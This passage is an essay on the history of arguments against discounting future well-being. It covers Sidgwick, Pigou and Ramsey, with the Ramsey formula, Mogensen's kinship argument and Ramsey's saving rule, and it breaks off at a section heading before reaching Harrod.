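# The case against pure time preference in Sidgwick, Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod

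## What pure time preference is, and Sidgwick's argument from impartiality

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. A person shows it by preferring a good day this year to an equally good and equally certain day in ten years. A government shows it when its economists compare the costs and benefits of a reservoir or a limit on carbon emissions and give less weight to people's well-being because they will live later. Four British writers rejected the practice: the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874, the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1928, and the economist Roy Harrod in 1948. People still quote them when they argue about how governments should value the future.

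Much of the recent argument has been about climate change, because people alive now would pay for emissions cuts and people not yet born would get much of the benefit. In the 2019 working paper *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen traces the disagreement between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern mainly to their views on discounting. Nordhaus discounted future well-being by 1.5% a year. Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, used 0.1%, and only to account for the chance that humanity will have died out.

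### Utility, goods and the Ramsey formula

Utility, in this literature, means how well off a person is at a time. Economists treat it as a quantity that they can add up across people and dates. Plenty of philosophers dispute the adding; egalitarians, for instance, think that the spread of well-being matters as well as the total. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the field, sets those disputes aside and writes the standard measure of how well things go overall like this:

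V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive at date t, c(t) is what each of them consumes, and u(c(t)) is the utility each gets from it, so N(t)u(c(t)) is total utility at that date. Δ(t) is the weight on that total, and the integral adds up the weighted totals over all dates. The formula assumes that everybody alive at a given date consumes the same amount, which Greaves admits is far from harmless. Someone with no pure time preference sets Δ(t) at 1 for every date. Someone with a constant pure rate of time preference, ρ, sets it at e^(−ρt), which shrinks by the same proportion every year.

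Small rates have large effects over long periods:

| ρ (per year) | Weight after 25 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |

At 3%, the suffering of twenty people a century from now counts for about as much as the same suffering in one person today.

None of this is about money yet. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the value of an extra unit of goods falls, whatever the reason. When a government uses it, economists also call it the social discount rate. It would normally be positive even if ρ were zero, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and later generations will probably be richer. Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of consumption adds, and the elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage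 by which it falls when consumption rises by one per cent. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, marginal utility falls by about η times g each year. Add any pure time preference, and the result is the Ramsey formula, a later textbook form of a condition in Ramsey's 1928 paper:

r = ρ + ηg

If ρ = 0, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, then r is 3%. After a century at that growth rate, people consume about 7.4 times as much as we do, so an extra £100 of goods adds only as much to their utility as £5 would add to ours. An economist who agreed with Sidgwick completely could therefore refuse to spend £10 today on a scheme that delivers £100 worth of goods in 2126. If consumption instead shrinks by 1% a year, r becomes −1.5%, and later goods matter more than present ones because poorer people will receive them. Rejecting pure time preference means giving future and present well-being equal weight, which does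 not require valuing future and present money equally.

People who reject pure time preference, such as Stern, may still put a small positive number in ρ's place to account for the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity runs a constant risk of 0.1% a year of dying out. The chance that anyone will be around to enjoy a benefit in a hundred years is then e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. An economist calculating the expected utility of that benefit multiplies by 0.90, as does one who simply cares 0.1% less with each passing year. If the risk of extinction fell, the first economist would give later people more weight, but the second would have no reason to. The first also holds that if the people of 2126 do exist, their pain counts in full. This extinction risk discount reflects probability, and Sidgwick had already allowed for it.

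### What Sidgwick argued, and where

Sidgwick held the chair of moral philosophy at Cambridge. His main book, *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick 1907, the seventh edition, published after his death), compares three ways people work out what they ought to do: pursuing their own happiness, following moral rules that seem self-evident, and pursuing everyone's happiness, which is utilitarianism. He discusses posterity in Book IV, while settling whose happiness goes into the utilitarian sum. He first includes animals, because it would be arbitrary to leave out any being that can feel pleasure. He then turns to future people whose interests seem to conflict with those of the living.

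Sidgwick argues that, on a universal view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness", and so posterity must concern a utilitarian as much as his contemporaries do. He makes one exception, for uncertainty: we know less about how our actions will affect later people, and we cannot be sure that there will be any. The second uncertainty is the basis for the extinction risk discount, which Stern put a figure on a century or so later. Sidgwick then asks how large the population ought to be, and answers that the best size is the one at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is highest. This is a separate question, because a reader can give equal weight to everyone who will live and still think his answer about population is wrong.

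As it stands, the sentence only states what follows from utilitarianism. Non-utilitarians need a reason to take up the universal standpoint, and Sidgwick tries to give one in Book III, chapter XIII. There he looks for moral principles as evident on reflection as a mathematical axiom, and he finds two by thinking about parts and wholes.

One principle is prudence. A person's good is made up of parts that occur at different times, and Sidgwick's maxim is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A later pleasure may deserve less weight because it is less certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week because we will have better means of enjoying it, but the difference in date alone is no reason to give either more weight. The other principle is benevolence. Universal good is made up of the goods of different individuals, and no individual's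 good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.

Prudence governs a single life, so it cannot settle the social case, even though it is the principle that mentions time. A woman could follow it perfectly, save hard for her old age, and care nothing about anybody born after her death. The people of 2126 are other people, and their claim on us rests on benevolence. For Sidgwick, the weight of a person's good depends only on how much good is at stake and how likely it is, so their date of birth is irrelevant, as are their rank and nationality.

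The social case is stronger for not depending on prudence, which is easier to doubt. In Book IV, Sidgwick asks why, if the self is only a series of feelings, as David Hume and his followers held, one part of the series should care more about another part than about somebody else's series. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on an economics blog, raises a more modern doubt. It argues that a person's impatience may be irrational, but so is supporting a basketball team, and a utilitarian who aims to satisfy preferences has to count both. This defence of discounting does not apply between generations, because no single person holds the preference. Prudence still matters for policy, however. In the formula that Greaves gives, Δ(t) attaches to dates, not people, so a positive ρ also discounts the later years of those now alive. A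 government that wants to set ρ at zero needs something like Sidgwick's first maxim to justify it for those years, though benevolence is enough for everyone not yet born.

Sidgwick's argument is usually dated to 1874, but he first put forward its axioms as his own doctrine in 1877. In the preface to the second edition, published that year, he explains that chapter XIII now states his own opinions directly, whereas in the first edition it only commented on other moralists. He calls most of the changes to Book IV inconsiderable, so the conclusion about posterity probably does date from 1874.

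Sidgwick says his principles seem self-evident to him, but he doesn't claim to have proved them. He takes comfort from finding much the same ideas in Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant. He also concedes that no argument will persuade an egoist who says only "my own happiness is my ultimate end". His argument works against an egoist who also claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because that egoist has to explain why other people's happiness is not. A whole generation could also refuse to take the universal point of view.

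### May a generation favour its own?

Hardly anyone argues that a generation may care only for itself. A more respectable argument for pure time preference is that people may favour those close to them, and the next generation is closer to us than the tenth. Sidgwick partly agreed. He says that in practice each of us ought chiefly to look after a limited number of people, generally in proportion to how closely we are connected with them, because that serves the universal good best. He saw this as a division of labour, and thought the happiness of people outside the circle was worth no less. The objection from partiality goes further in treating our ties to particular people as reasons in their own right to favour them. Stern, who opposes pure time preference, called it the only ethical argument for a positive rate that has "some traction".

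Mogensen's case rests on a gap in the usual statement of impartiality. The philosopher Simon Caney had argued that a person's place in time is not the kind of feature that can affect their moral status. Mogensen replies that equal status does not rule out partiality. A man can care more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status or that everyone ought to put her first. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. Applied to generations, they permit what Mogensen calls discounting for kinship, in which we favour our children most, our grandchildren rather less, and so on.

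Derek Parfit had dismissed the idea in less than a page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of his two grounds was that special ties make no difference when the effect is a grave harm. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, and he gives the good example of a runaway trolley. Most of us think the case against diverting it from five people onto one is much stronger when the one is your own child. He adds that large policies change which people are born, so in a few centuries there may be nobody whom a policy has left worse off than they would otherwise have been, which makes it awkward to rely on the notion of harm.

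Parfit's other point holds up better. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. As kinship becomes more distant, this added concern shrinks towards nothing but the ordinary concern does not, so a remote descendant can never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant ρ eventually violates that limit because it drives the descendant's weight towards zero.

Mogensen accepts the limit and works out what it implies. At a rate of 1.5%, compounded yearly, a benefit 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. Defending that weight would require us to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which he calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500, leaving aside the risk of extinction. At a steady 1.5%, the weight reaches that floor in a little over four centuries, after which ρ would have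 to be zero. Even at the floor, a benefit to a large enough population in the far future can outweigh everything we do for ourselves, so appealing to kinship does not free the living from heavy demands.

A known drawback of a falling rate is that a plan that looks best today can look wrong to a later planner, even though nobody has learned anything new. Mogensen answers that successive generations are different people with different loyalties, so disagreement between them is not irrational in the way a change of mind would be in one person. That seems fair, but governments would still be making long-term plans that they can expect their successors to undo.

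Another problem is that kinship depends on who people are, not on when they live. Suppose the citizens of a rich country must choose between cutting emissions, for the sake of people who will live in poor countries later, and paying for clean water in those countries now. Most of them are unrelated to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier one. Mogensen responds by treating the choice as one that a group makes together. He considers two parents, strangers to each other, who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. One of the three is the first parent's child, another is the second's, and the third is unrelated to either. Together the parents have most reason to save the two children, although neither parent alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Similarly, "the world community now" might have reasons to favour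 the next generation as a whole. Every future person is a descendant of that community, so one shared rate makes sense again. Mogensen kept this conclusion in the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2022, but he leaves open who belongs to the community and how a group acquires the reasons that parents have. There is also still a minimum that we owe future people, since we would owe something to human beings we discovered on another planet, and we can hardly owe our descendants less.

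In decisions that humanity takes as a whole, then, special ties could support at most a discount rate that falls to zero. A constant rate that depends only on date needs some other defence.

Whether a government may act even on the falling rate depends partly on the purpose of its calculations. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers have imposed on economists a commitment they need not accept. Mogensen explains this as the commitment that a social welfare function, the formula that ranks outcomes, must be agent-neutral, meaning the same whoever is choosing. Without that commitment, the calculation can include partiality. Kelleher considers three further objections and concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, but ends with an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against it as much of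 welfare economics now uses it. Greaves points out that such a formula is most naturally read as a measure of overall good. On that reading, a minister may be permitted to favour the living, but should not record that partiality as a lower value for later happiness.

The argument has a further problem when applied to national governments, whose special duties are to their citizens. A person born in 2126 will be as much a citizen as one born this year. Citizenship may be a reason to put compatriots before foreigners at any date, but it does not weaken over the years as kinship does. Mogensen also thinks that a generation is merely permitted to put itself before its descendants, so the argument gives no government a duty to discount on the present generation's behalf.

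### Philosophers after Sidgwick

Opposition to pure time preference has long since spread beyond utilitarians. Nordhaus complained that Stern's refusal to discount came out of "the British utilitarian tradition", a description that fits Sidgwick. But Mogensen quotes John Rawls, the best-known twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, who saw no grounds for discounting future well-being for pure time preference. Caney also rejects utilitarianism. Parfit argued against pure time preference in 1984 and again in 1992, in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, written with the economist Tyler Cowen. Mogensen disagrees with them, but he describes the opinion that ρ should be zero as broadly shared among moral philosophers.

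The most recent users of Sidgwick's argument are longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Stefan Riedener says their standard argument assumes that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries, which is essentially Sidgwick's premise.

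Some philosophers dispute the premise. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that concern for future well-being should diminish over time, partly because of special duties. According to *Longtermism and its limits*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, others appeal to duties towards fellow citizens that hold even when fulfilling them leaves later generations somewhat worse off. Riedener's own objection is that caring equally about far-future people would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He does not base this on discounting, which he finds either unwarranted or too weak to block the longtermists' argument, and he thinks we should plausibly be doing much more for the far future than we do.

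## Pigou in 1920: discounting as a fault of foresight

Sidgwick needed a moral principle to reject pure time preference, but Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, treated it as a mistake that makes future satisfactions look smaller than they are. Pigou held the chair of political economy at Cambridge and wanted economics to be useful to governments. He discusses the future in a few pages of the chapter "Desires and Satisfactions", as an exception to a rule about money.

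### What money measures

For Pigou, economic welfare consists of the satisfactions that economists can relate to a sum of money. The relation is indirect. If a man will pay more for a book than for a theatre ticket, he wants the book more, but he may not enjoy it more. People often misjudge what they will enjoy, but Pigou also held that even someone who foresees his pleasures correctly may not desire them in proportion to their size. He quoted Sidgwick in support. Aldrich (2023) notes in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* that Pigou had already discussed the point in a 1903 article and decided that it made no practical difference in the most important cases. Pigou repeated the point in his 1951 article *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, where he used "utility" to mean satisfaction and refused to use it for desire.

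In 1920 Pigou still thought that the gap hardly mattered for food, clothing and most other things that people buy for their own use. He saw one very important exception, which was people's attitude to the future.

This exception seems to have been new. Pigou's earlier treatise, *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), mentions the gap between desire and satisfaction, but Aldrich's outline of its opening part includes no separate chapter on the subject, and *A.C. Pigou's Wealth and Welfare* (McLure 2012) describes its contents without mentioning any neglect of the future. The contents pages of the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) already summarise the whole argument, including the case for State action to conserve natural resources. The fourth edition (1932) divides the chapter into seven sections instead of six, but Pigou does not list the chapter among the main changes to the third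 or fourth edition.

### The defective telescope

Pigou says that people generally prefer a present pleasure to a future one of the same size, even when the future one is certain. He thinks this preference shows only that "our telescopic faculty is defective" (the 1932 wording), so that we see future pleasures on a diminished scale. It cannot show that the present pleasure is bigger, since he has stipulated that the two are equal.

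As proof, Pigou says that past pleasures shrink in exactly the same way, once we allow for our habit of forgetting unpleasant incidents. He needs this point because someone who really thought earlier pleasures better than later ones ought to rate last year's holiday above this year's. If last year's holiday seems smaller too, nearness to the present is affecting his judgment, just as distance affects how large objects look. The philosopher Callender (2022) draws the same distinction between wanting something earlier and wanting it closer to now in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*

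Pigou then considers whether people lose anything by having to wait when they would rather not. Suppose a woman wants a holiday this year but has to take it next year. Her preference is frustrated this year, but next year she will prefer having the holiday then to having already had it, and that preference will be satisfied. Pigou thinks the frustration and the satisfaction balance, and she still has a pleasure of the same size.

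Pigou illustrates the loss from impatience with a man who discounts perfectly certain satisfactions at 5% a year. The man will work for next year only if a bit of extra effort yields 1.05 times as much satisfaction as it would if spent on the present. For ten years ahead it must yield 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times as much, and for fifty years about 11.5 times. Suppose a day's work would bring him 100 units of satisfaction now, or 150 in ten years if he spent it draining a field. He values the later 150 at only about 92 now, so he takes the 100 and loses 50 units over his life. Pigou concludes that people enjoy far less total satisfaction than they could, because they divide their resources between present and future on the basis of a "wholly irrational preference".

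His 5% applies to satisfaction, so it is ρ in the Ramsey formula, not r. If the man's consumption were growing at 2% a year and η were 1.5, he would want a return of 8% on his savings. Pigou would object only to the five percentage points that come from ρ.

### Is it a mistake?

A man may agree that next year's pleasure will be exactly as great as this year's and still care about it less, just as he may agree that a stranger's toothache hurts as much as his daughter's and still care more about hers. He has not misjudged the size of any pleasure or pain. To show that caring less about the later pleasure is irrational, Pigou needs the further premise that we ought to care equally about equal pleasures whenever they come. He assumes this premise, which is Sidgwick's maxim of prudence, without arguing for it, and the comparison with a telescope makes the assumption easy to miss.

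The 50 units in the example count as a loss only if we add up the man's satisfactions regardless of when they occur, which he declines to do, so the example does not settle the matter either.

Most economists now use a different test of rationality, and Pigou's man passes it. As Callender explains, the economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind of discounting that lets a person who keeps reconsidering his plans stick to them. Someone with a constant rate of 5% never regrets today's plan merely because time has passed. In the tradition that descends from David Hume, we can criticise preferences only for being inconsistent with one another, so we have no grounds to criticise his. Philosophers still commonly side with Pigou, and Callender reports that many dismiss discounting the future as obviously irrational. Strotz's result gives them no reason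 to change their minds, because a man who does not discount at all is just as consistent.

Pigou is most convincing about people who fail to picture the future. A clerk of twenty-five who puts nothing into a pension because she cannot imagine being seventy, and who later regrets it, has made something like the error he describes. How much impatience is of this kind is a question for psychologists, who can at least check his claim about the past.

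### Do past and future shrink alike?

Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), in *A Wrinkle in Time*, compared the value that people put on past and future events equally far from the present. *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, a philosopher's post on a University of Sheffield blog, reports that one of their questions was what payment would be fair for five hours of data entry. People wanted more for future events than for identical past ones, though on Pigou's account the two should be valued equally. They also offered more for future events when they imagined compensating somebody else. The difference held when one group valued the past event and another the future one, but disappeared when the same people valued both, which Caruso and colleagues take as a sign that the participants thought it irrational. Thinking about future events stirred stronger feelings, and this explained the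 difference.

Derek Parfit's thought experiments are even harder to reconcile with Pigou's symmetry. They bring out a strong inclination in many people to accept a much greater pain in the past to avoid a small one in the future, such as ten hours of pain yesterday rather than one hour tomorrow. Someone who discounted past and future equally at 5% a year would choose the single hour, because a day in either direction shrinks a pain by only about one part in 7,500. However, Callender cites a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues in which the preference for past pain was weaker than philosophers had often supposed.

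We may prefer our pains to be in the past because dreading a pain is worse than remembering it, which would make the preference reasonable. The experiments in *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* suggest that this explains some people's preferences some of the time, at most. They give some indirect support to a rival explanation, that we feel more strongly about the future than the past and pay more attention to it.

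Pigou was therefore probably wrong to say that the past shrinks in exactly the same way, and his proof fails, but his diagnosis could still be right. Comparing a past event with a future one at the same distance does not measure how quickly value falls as events move further off. Value may fall in both directions, from a lower starting point for the past. A telescopic faculty that shrinks one side more than the other is no less defective. The participants who dropped the difference once they saw both cases behaved much as people do when they notice an illusion.

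Even his argument about the postponed holiday still holds. If people care little about pleasures that are over, the woman will be all the more pleased next year that her holiday is still to come. But perfect symmetry between past and future would not have proved Pigou right, because a person can knowingly care most about what is close to the present.

*Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* describes a disagreement among philosophers, in similar terms, about the past. Some think it reasonable to prefer that bad things be in the past, while others object that position in time alone should not matter and that people with this preference choose lives with more pain in them. The latter objection is very close to Pigou's complaint about saving.

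### When the later satisfaction is someone else's

Pigou gives a separate reason why people neglect the distant future: they expect to be dead by then. Even a man with perfect foresight would desire a satisfaction fifty years away less keenly if somebody else were likely to have it. It might go to a child whose interests he regards as nearly his own, or to a person he scarcely cares about. The longer the wait, the more likely his children and friends are to have died too.

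Financial markets can partly overcome this problem. Suppose £100 invested today grows at 5% a year and pays out about £1,147 after fifty years. Instead of waiting, the investor can sell his claim after a year for £105, and the buyer can do the same a year later. Pigou thought this device had a very narrow application. A landowner who plants a forest on his own estate cannot use it, and a company's investors cannot count on a steady market for shares that pay no dividend.

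Caring more about oneself than about one's successors is not a failure of foresight, and Pigou does not call it irrational. When he turns to policy, he lists "our irrational discounting" and "our preference for ourselves over our descendants" separately. People who cite the telescopic faculty against discounting the well-being of the unborn therefore go beyond what he argued. A man can foresee how much his great-grandchildren will suffer and not mind. The objection to him is moral, and it goes back to Sidgwick's principle of benevolence.

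### Coal, fish and the trustee of the unborn

Pigou says both causes lead people to create too little new capital and use up too much of what exists. He quotes the statistician Robert Giffen on a tunnel between Ireland and Great Britain, which might benefit the community enormously but would not repay its builder for a long time. People neglect forests and waterworks for the same reason. Mining companies hurry to extract the best coal by methods that bury poorer but still valuable seams for ever. Fishermen ignore breeding seasons until a species is in danger, and farmers exhaust their soil. Pigou also objects to burning huge amounts of coal in fast ships to save an hour on an Atlantic crossing, because coal may then run short and prevent some later traveller from crossing.

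Not all of these are good examples of impatience. A fisherman who spares the breeding stock leaves it for his rivals to catch, so a fleet of perfectly patient men might still wipe out a species. Pigou's own distinction between what an investment returns to the investor and what it returns to society explains this better. McLure considers that distinction the most enduring contribution of the 1912 book. Conserving fish requires rules about who may catch them, whatever the fishermen's rate of time preference.

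Pigou reasons that if people already save too little, a tax that falls more heavily on saving than on spending makes matters worse, unless it improves the distribution of wealth enough to compensate. He gives property taxes and death duties as examples, and he thinks the English income tax has the same fault although it appears neutral. He wants proposals to exempt saved income "carefully weighed", but concedes that a government may have to keep taxes that discourage saving, either for fairness between rich and poor or for ease of administration.

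Pigou's best-known statement of policy is that government is "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". He says it has a clear duty to watch over exhaustible natural resources and, if necessary, to pass laws to protect them from "rash and reckless spoliation". In support, he mentions the conservation movement in the United States and wide agreement that the State should protect the future to some degree. He gives no argument for the duty itself, but it fits his general method, which counts later people's satisfactions as part of economic welfare.

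Pigou is more cautious about how far the State should go as trustee. Nobody, he says, thinks it should force people to treat present and future wealth as exactly equal in importance. Production may develop in ways we cannot predict, nations die, and eventually the human race will too. These reasons for giving future goods less weight do not depend on impatience, and Sidgwick had allowed for uncertainty of this sort.

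Pigou also sees a valid case for encouraging investments that take many years to pay off, if governments are competent enough to choose them. But while he gives the government, as trustee, a plain duty to stop waste, he gives it only a qualified licence to make people save. Even if welfare would rise if a man who now invests a tenth of his income chose to invest half, it might not rise if the government compelled him to, or pushed him into it with taxes and subsidies. He is still free to decide how much to work, and if he cannot use his earnings as he likes, he may earn less, leaving less for both the present and the future.

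### How economists received the argument

Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, traces complaints about impatience back to Hume and Jeremy Bentham, both of whom expected government to counteract it. Pigou's teacher Alfred Marshall compared impatient people to "children who pick the plums out of their pudding". In Robinson's view, Marshall's colleagues Pigou and Ramsey were the first to work out the full implications of this low opinion of impatience.

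The book as a whole was well received. Takami (2012), in *The Sanguine Science*, quotes an anonymous Cambridge reviewer who in 1921 saw it as a general call for state intervention, far from the old belief that all was for the best. Collard (2013), in *Pigou*, also describes a warm reception, but says that half a century later economists considered Pigou's welfare economics outdated.

The change that mattered most for Pigou's chapter came in the 1930s. Robinson describes how economists such as John Hicks, and later Paul Samuelson, rebuilt their theory on people's preferences and stopped treating utility as well-being. Robinson goes too far when he equates Pigou's satisfactions with objective needs, because Pigou meant states of mind, but he is right about the effect. If utility is only a record of what people prefer, desire cannot fall short of it, and we can no longer state Pigou's complaint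 about the future. Whether governments should adopt their citizens' impatience became a separate dispute.

According to Collard, Pigou's worry about the future had already led him to encourage Ramsey to write the 1928 paper on saving.

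## Ramsey in 1928: how much a nation should save if it does not discount

*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey 1928), the paper that Pigou encouraged, came out in December 1928, when Ramsey was twenty-five. In it, Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Sidgwick and Pigou had condemned pure time preference without calculating how a society free of it would behave. Ramsey did the calculation, and the rate of saving it called for was so high that some economists later used it as an argument for discounting.

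### One assumption among several

Ramsey begins with the simplifying assumptions that the community lasts for ever and that its numbers, capacity for enjoyment and dislike of work never change. He also assumes that enjoyments at different dates can be added together, and that no inventions appear except those that growing wealth brings about. He emphasises one further assumption, that the community does not discount later enjoyments. He calls discounting them "ethically indefensible" and attributes it merely to "weakness of the imagination", but adds in the same sentence that he will include a discount rate later in the paper. He ignores the distribution of income.

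Ramsey says nothing more about the ethics. His famous clause combines Sidgwick's moral verdict with a diagnosis close to Pigou's claim that our "telescopic faculty" is defective, and he argues for neither. The diagnosis is open to the same objection as Pigou's, that a person can picture the future clearly and still care less about it. Beard and Kaczmarek think Ramsey was merely repeating a view that Pigou had made orthodox.

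Ramsey also blurs Sidgwick's distinction between prudence and benevolence by treating the community as one being that never dies. According to Duarte and Misak's *Frank Ramsey's place in the history of mathematical economics* (2022), some scholars read this community as a typical individual and others as a way of measuring the welfare of society.

Ramsey also assumes that no later generation will selfishly consume the savings and that no disaster will destroy them. Sidgwick had made an exception for uncertainty. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Ramsey's Cambridge colleague John Maynard Keynes suggested a similar one to him, discounting later well-being for the chance that it would never come about, and that Ramsey neither accepted the idea nor argued against it.

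### Bliss

If a community lasts for ever and does not discount, its total enjoyment is usually infinite. A community that stays at 5 units of utility a year and one that climbs to 8 both have infinite totals, so comparing the totals cannot show that the second does better.

Ramsey avoids this by arguing that economic causes alone can never raise enjoyment beyond some finite maximum rate, which he calls Bliss. As a community accumulates capital, its enjoyment rises until more capital would add nothing to its income or leisure, or until its people are enjoying life as much as they can. Enjoyment might also approach Bliss without ever reaching it. Ramsey then adds up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, rather than enjoyment itself, and looks for the plan with the smallest total.

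Suppose Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment a year. A community that stays at 5 forever falls short by 3 every year, so its total shortfall is infinite. One that stays at 4 for twenty years and then reaches 8 has a total shortfall of only 80. Any plan that never approaches Bliss is therefore infinitely worse than one that gets there quickly enough. But the community should not save its whole income, because the more it saves, the less it enjoys on the way.

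### The saving rule

Ramsey found the best compromise with the calculus of variations, a method for choosing a whole path over time instead of a single number. Keynes showed him a shorter way. Suppose the community saves £z a year and is considering whether to spend one more pound this year. It would gain the marginal utility of that pound. But it would save only £(z − 1), so it would need about 1/z of a year longer to build up the capital it would otherwise have had by the year's end. After that it would follow the same path as before, 1/z of a year late. Over the whole of time it would spend 1/z of a year less at Bliss and 1/z of a year more at its present level. On the best plan, the gain equals the loss:

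marginal utility = (Bliss − present utility) / z

Multiplying both sides by z gives the Keynes–Ramsey saving rule:

saving × marginal utility = Bliss − present utility

Without discounting, the lost fraction of a year at Bliss counts in full against the enjoyment a pound would buy today, even if the loss is centuries away. With discounting, the weight of that loss would depend on when it occurred, and Ramsey notes that Keynes's shortcut then no longer works.

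To illustrate the rule, Ramsey made up a table of incomes and utilities:

| Family income per year | Utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

A family with £500 should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. Ramsey fits a curve to the first three rows and finds that marginal utility at £200 is 1/60. Multiplying this by the £300 saved also gives 5. If the family spent £400 and saved only £100, one more pound of spending would add about 0.005 to its utility, but the resulting delay of a hundredth of a year would subtract about 0.035, so it should save more.

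The family saves 60% of its income. Ramsey admits that this is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

He was also struck that the rate of interest does not appear in the rule. A community with a given income should save the same amount at any interest rate other than zero, whether 2% or 10%. In Keynes's reasoning, the length of the delay depends on how much the community was saving, not on what the savings earn.

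Ramsey knew that his assumptions left out a lot. Population growth would be a reason to save even more. Inventions could be a reason to save more or less, because they create new needs that earlier saving would help to meet, but also make income easier to earn. He thought the most serious omission was the risk of wars and earthquakes, which destroy capital as well as the interest on it.

### What happens if people do discount

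In the second part of the paper Ramsey studies discounting, which he has just condemned. His example is a pure rate of time preference of about ¾% a year, at which enjoyment today counts roughly twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. He says the rate has to be constant for successive generations to share the same preferences. If people in 1928 discounted more steeply over the next fifty years than afterwards, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate. People alive in 2000 would use the higher rate, so the two generations would disagree about how much to save. In 1955 Strotz made much the same point about individuals.

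If the return on investment, r, is higher than ρ, the community goes on saving and its consumption rises. Marginal utility falls at a rate of r − ρ a year, which is the condition behind the Ramsey formula. If ρ is higher than r, the community uses up its capital, borrows what it can, and its consumption falls towards subsistence.

Ramsey also found that discounting the future affects saving in the same way as caring less about high incomes. If the interest rate is 4% and the community discounts future utility at 1% a year, it saves as if it did not discount but raised every marginal utility to the power 4/3. A pound worth half as much to a richer generation as to the present one would then count for about 0.4 as much instead of 0.5.

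The paper ends with families who live for ever and discount at different rates. If the interest rate settles at 4%, families who discount at 3% keep saving until they reach Bliss, and those who discount at 5% keep borrowing until they can borrow no more. Society divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *Varying Time Preference*, a history of economics page on the HET Website, credits R. A. Becker with confirming this result in 1980. It adds that Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey showed in 1984 that the result can fail if people's enjoyment at one date depends on what they consume at others.

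Ramsey draws no moral from the two classes. Beard and Kaczmarek believe the passage originally led into his ideas about how the state should raise and redistribute money, which he published separately on Keynes's advice. The published passage predicts what will happen to impatient families but does not show that their impatience is wrong.

### The talk of 1925

Ramsey had spoken very differently about the far future in February 1925. He told the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge, that he saw the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. One day the world would cool and everything would die, he said, but that was a long way off, and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

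The economist Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers three explanations for the difference between Ramsey's talk and his 1928 paper. Ramsey may have changed his mind by 1928, or he may have written more piously for a journal than he talked among friends. The third explanation, which Dasgupta finds entirely convincing, comes from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who suggests that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper the rate that a society ought to use. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect instead that Ramsey, who disliked ethical absolutes, borrowed Pigou's principles only to give his calculations a coherent moral framework.

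Akao's explanation fits the wording best. Ramsey was telling his friends how the world looked to him, and a person can admit to a perspective without wanting a government to adopt it. Still, he did not suggest to them that he considered his perspective a weakness of imagination.

### Thirty-five years of neglect

According to Gaspard's *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (2003), few Cambridge economists found the paper convincing, and it was forgotten for about thirty-five years. The mathematics put some people off, but Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), mainly blames the Great Depression. About a quarter of workers in Europe and the United States were unemployed, so economists had little interest in a theory of the long run that assumed full employment.

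Interest in Ramsey's work revived after the Second World War, when newly independent countries were planning their development. David Cass, whose name economists often attach to the modern version of the model, drafted his version in 1963 before he had read Ramsey. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, quotes him as saying that the discovery embarrassed him. The revival also brought two serious objections to setting ρ at zero.

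### Can infinitely many generations count equally?

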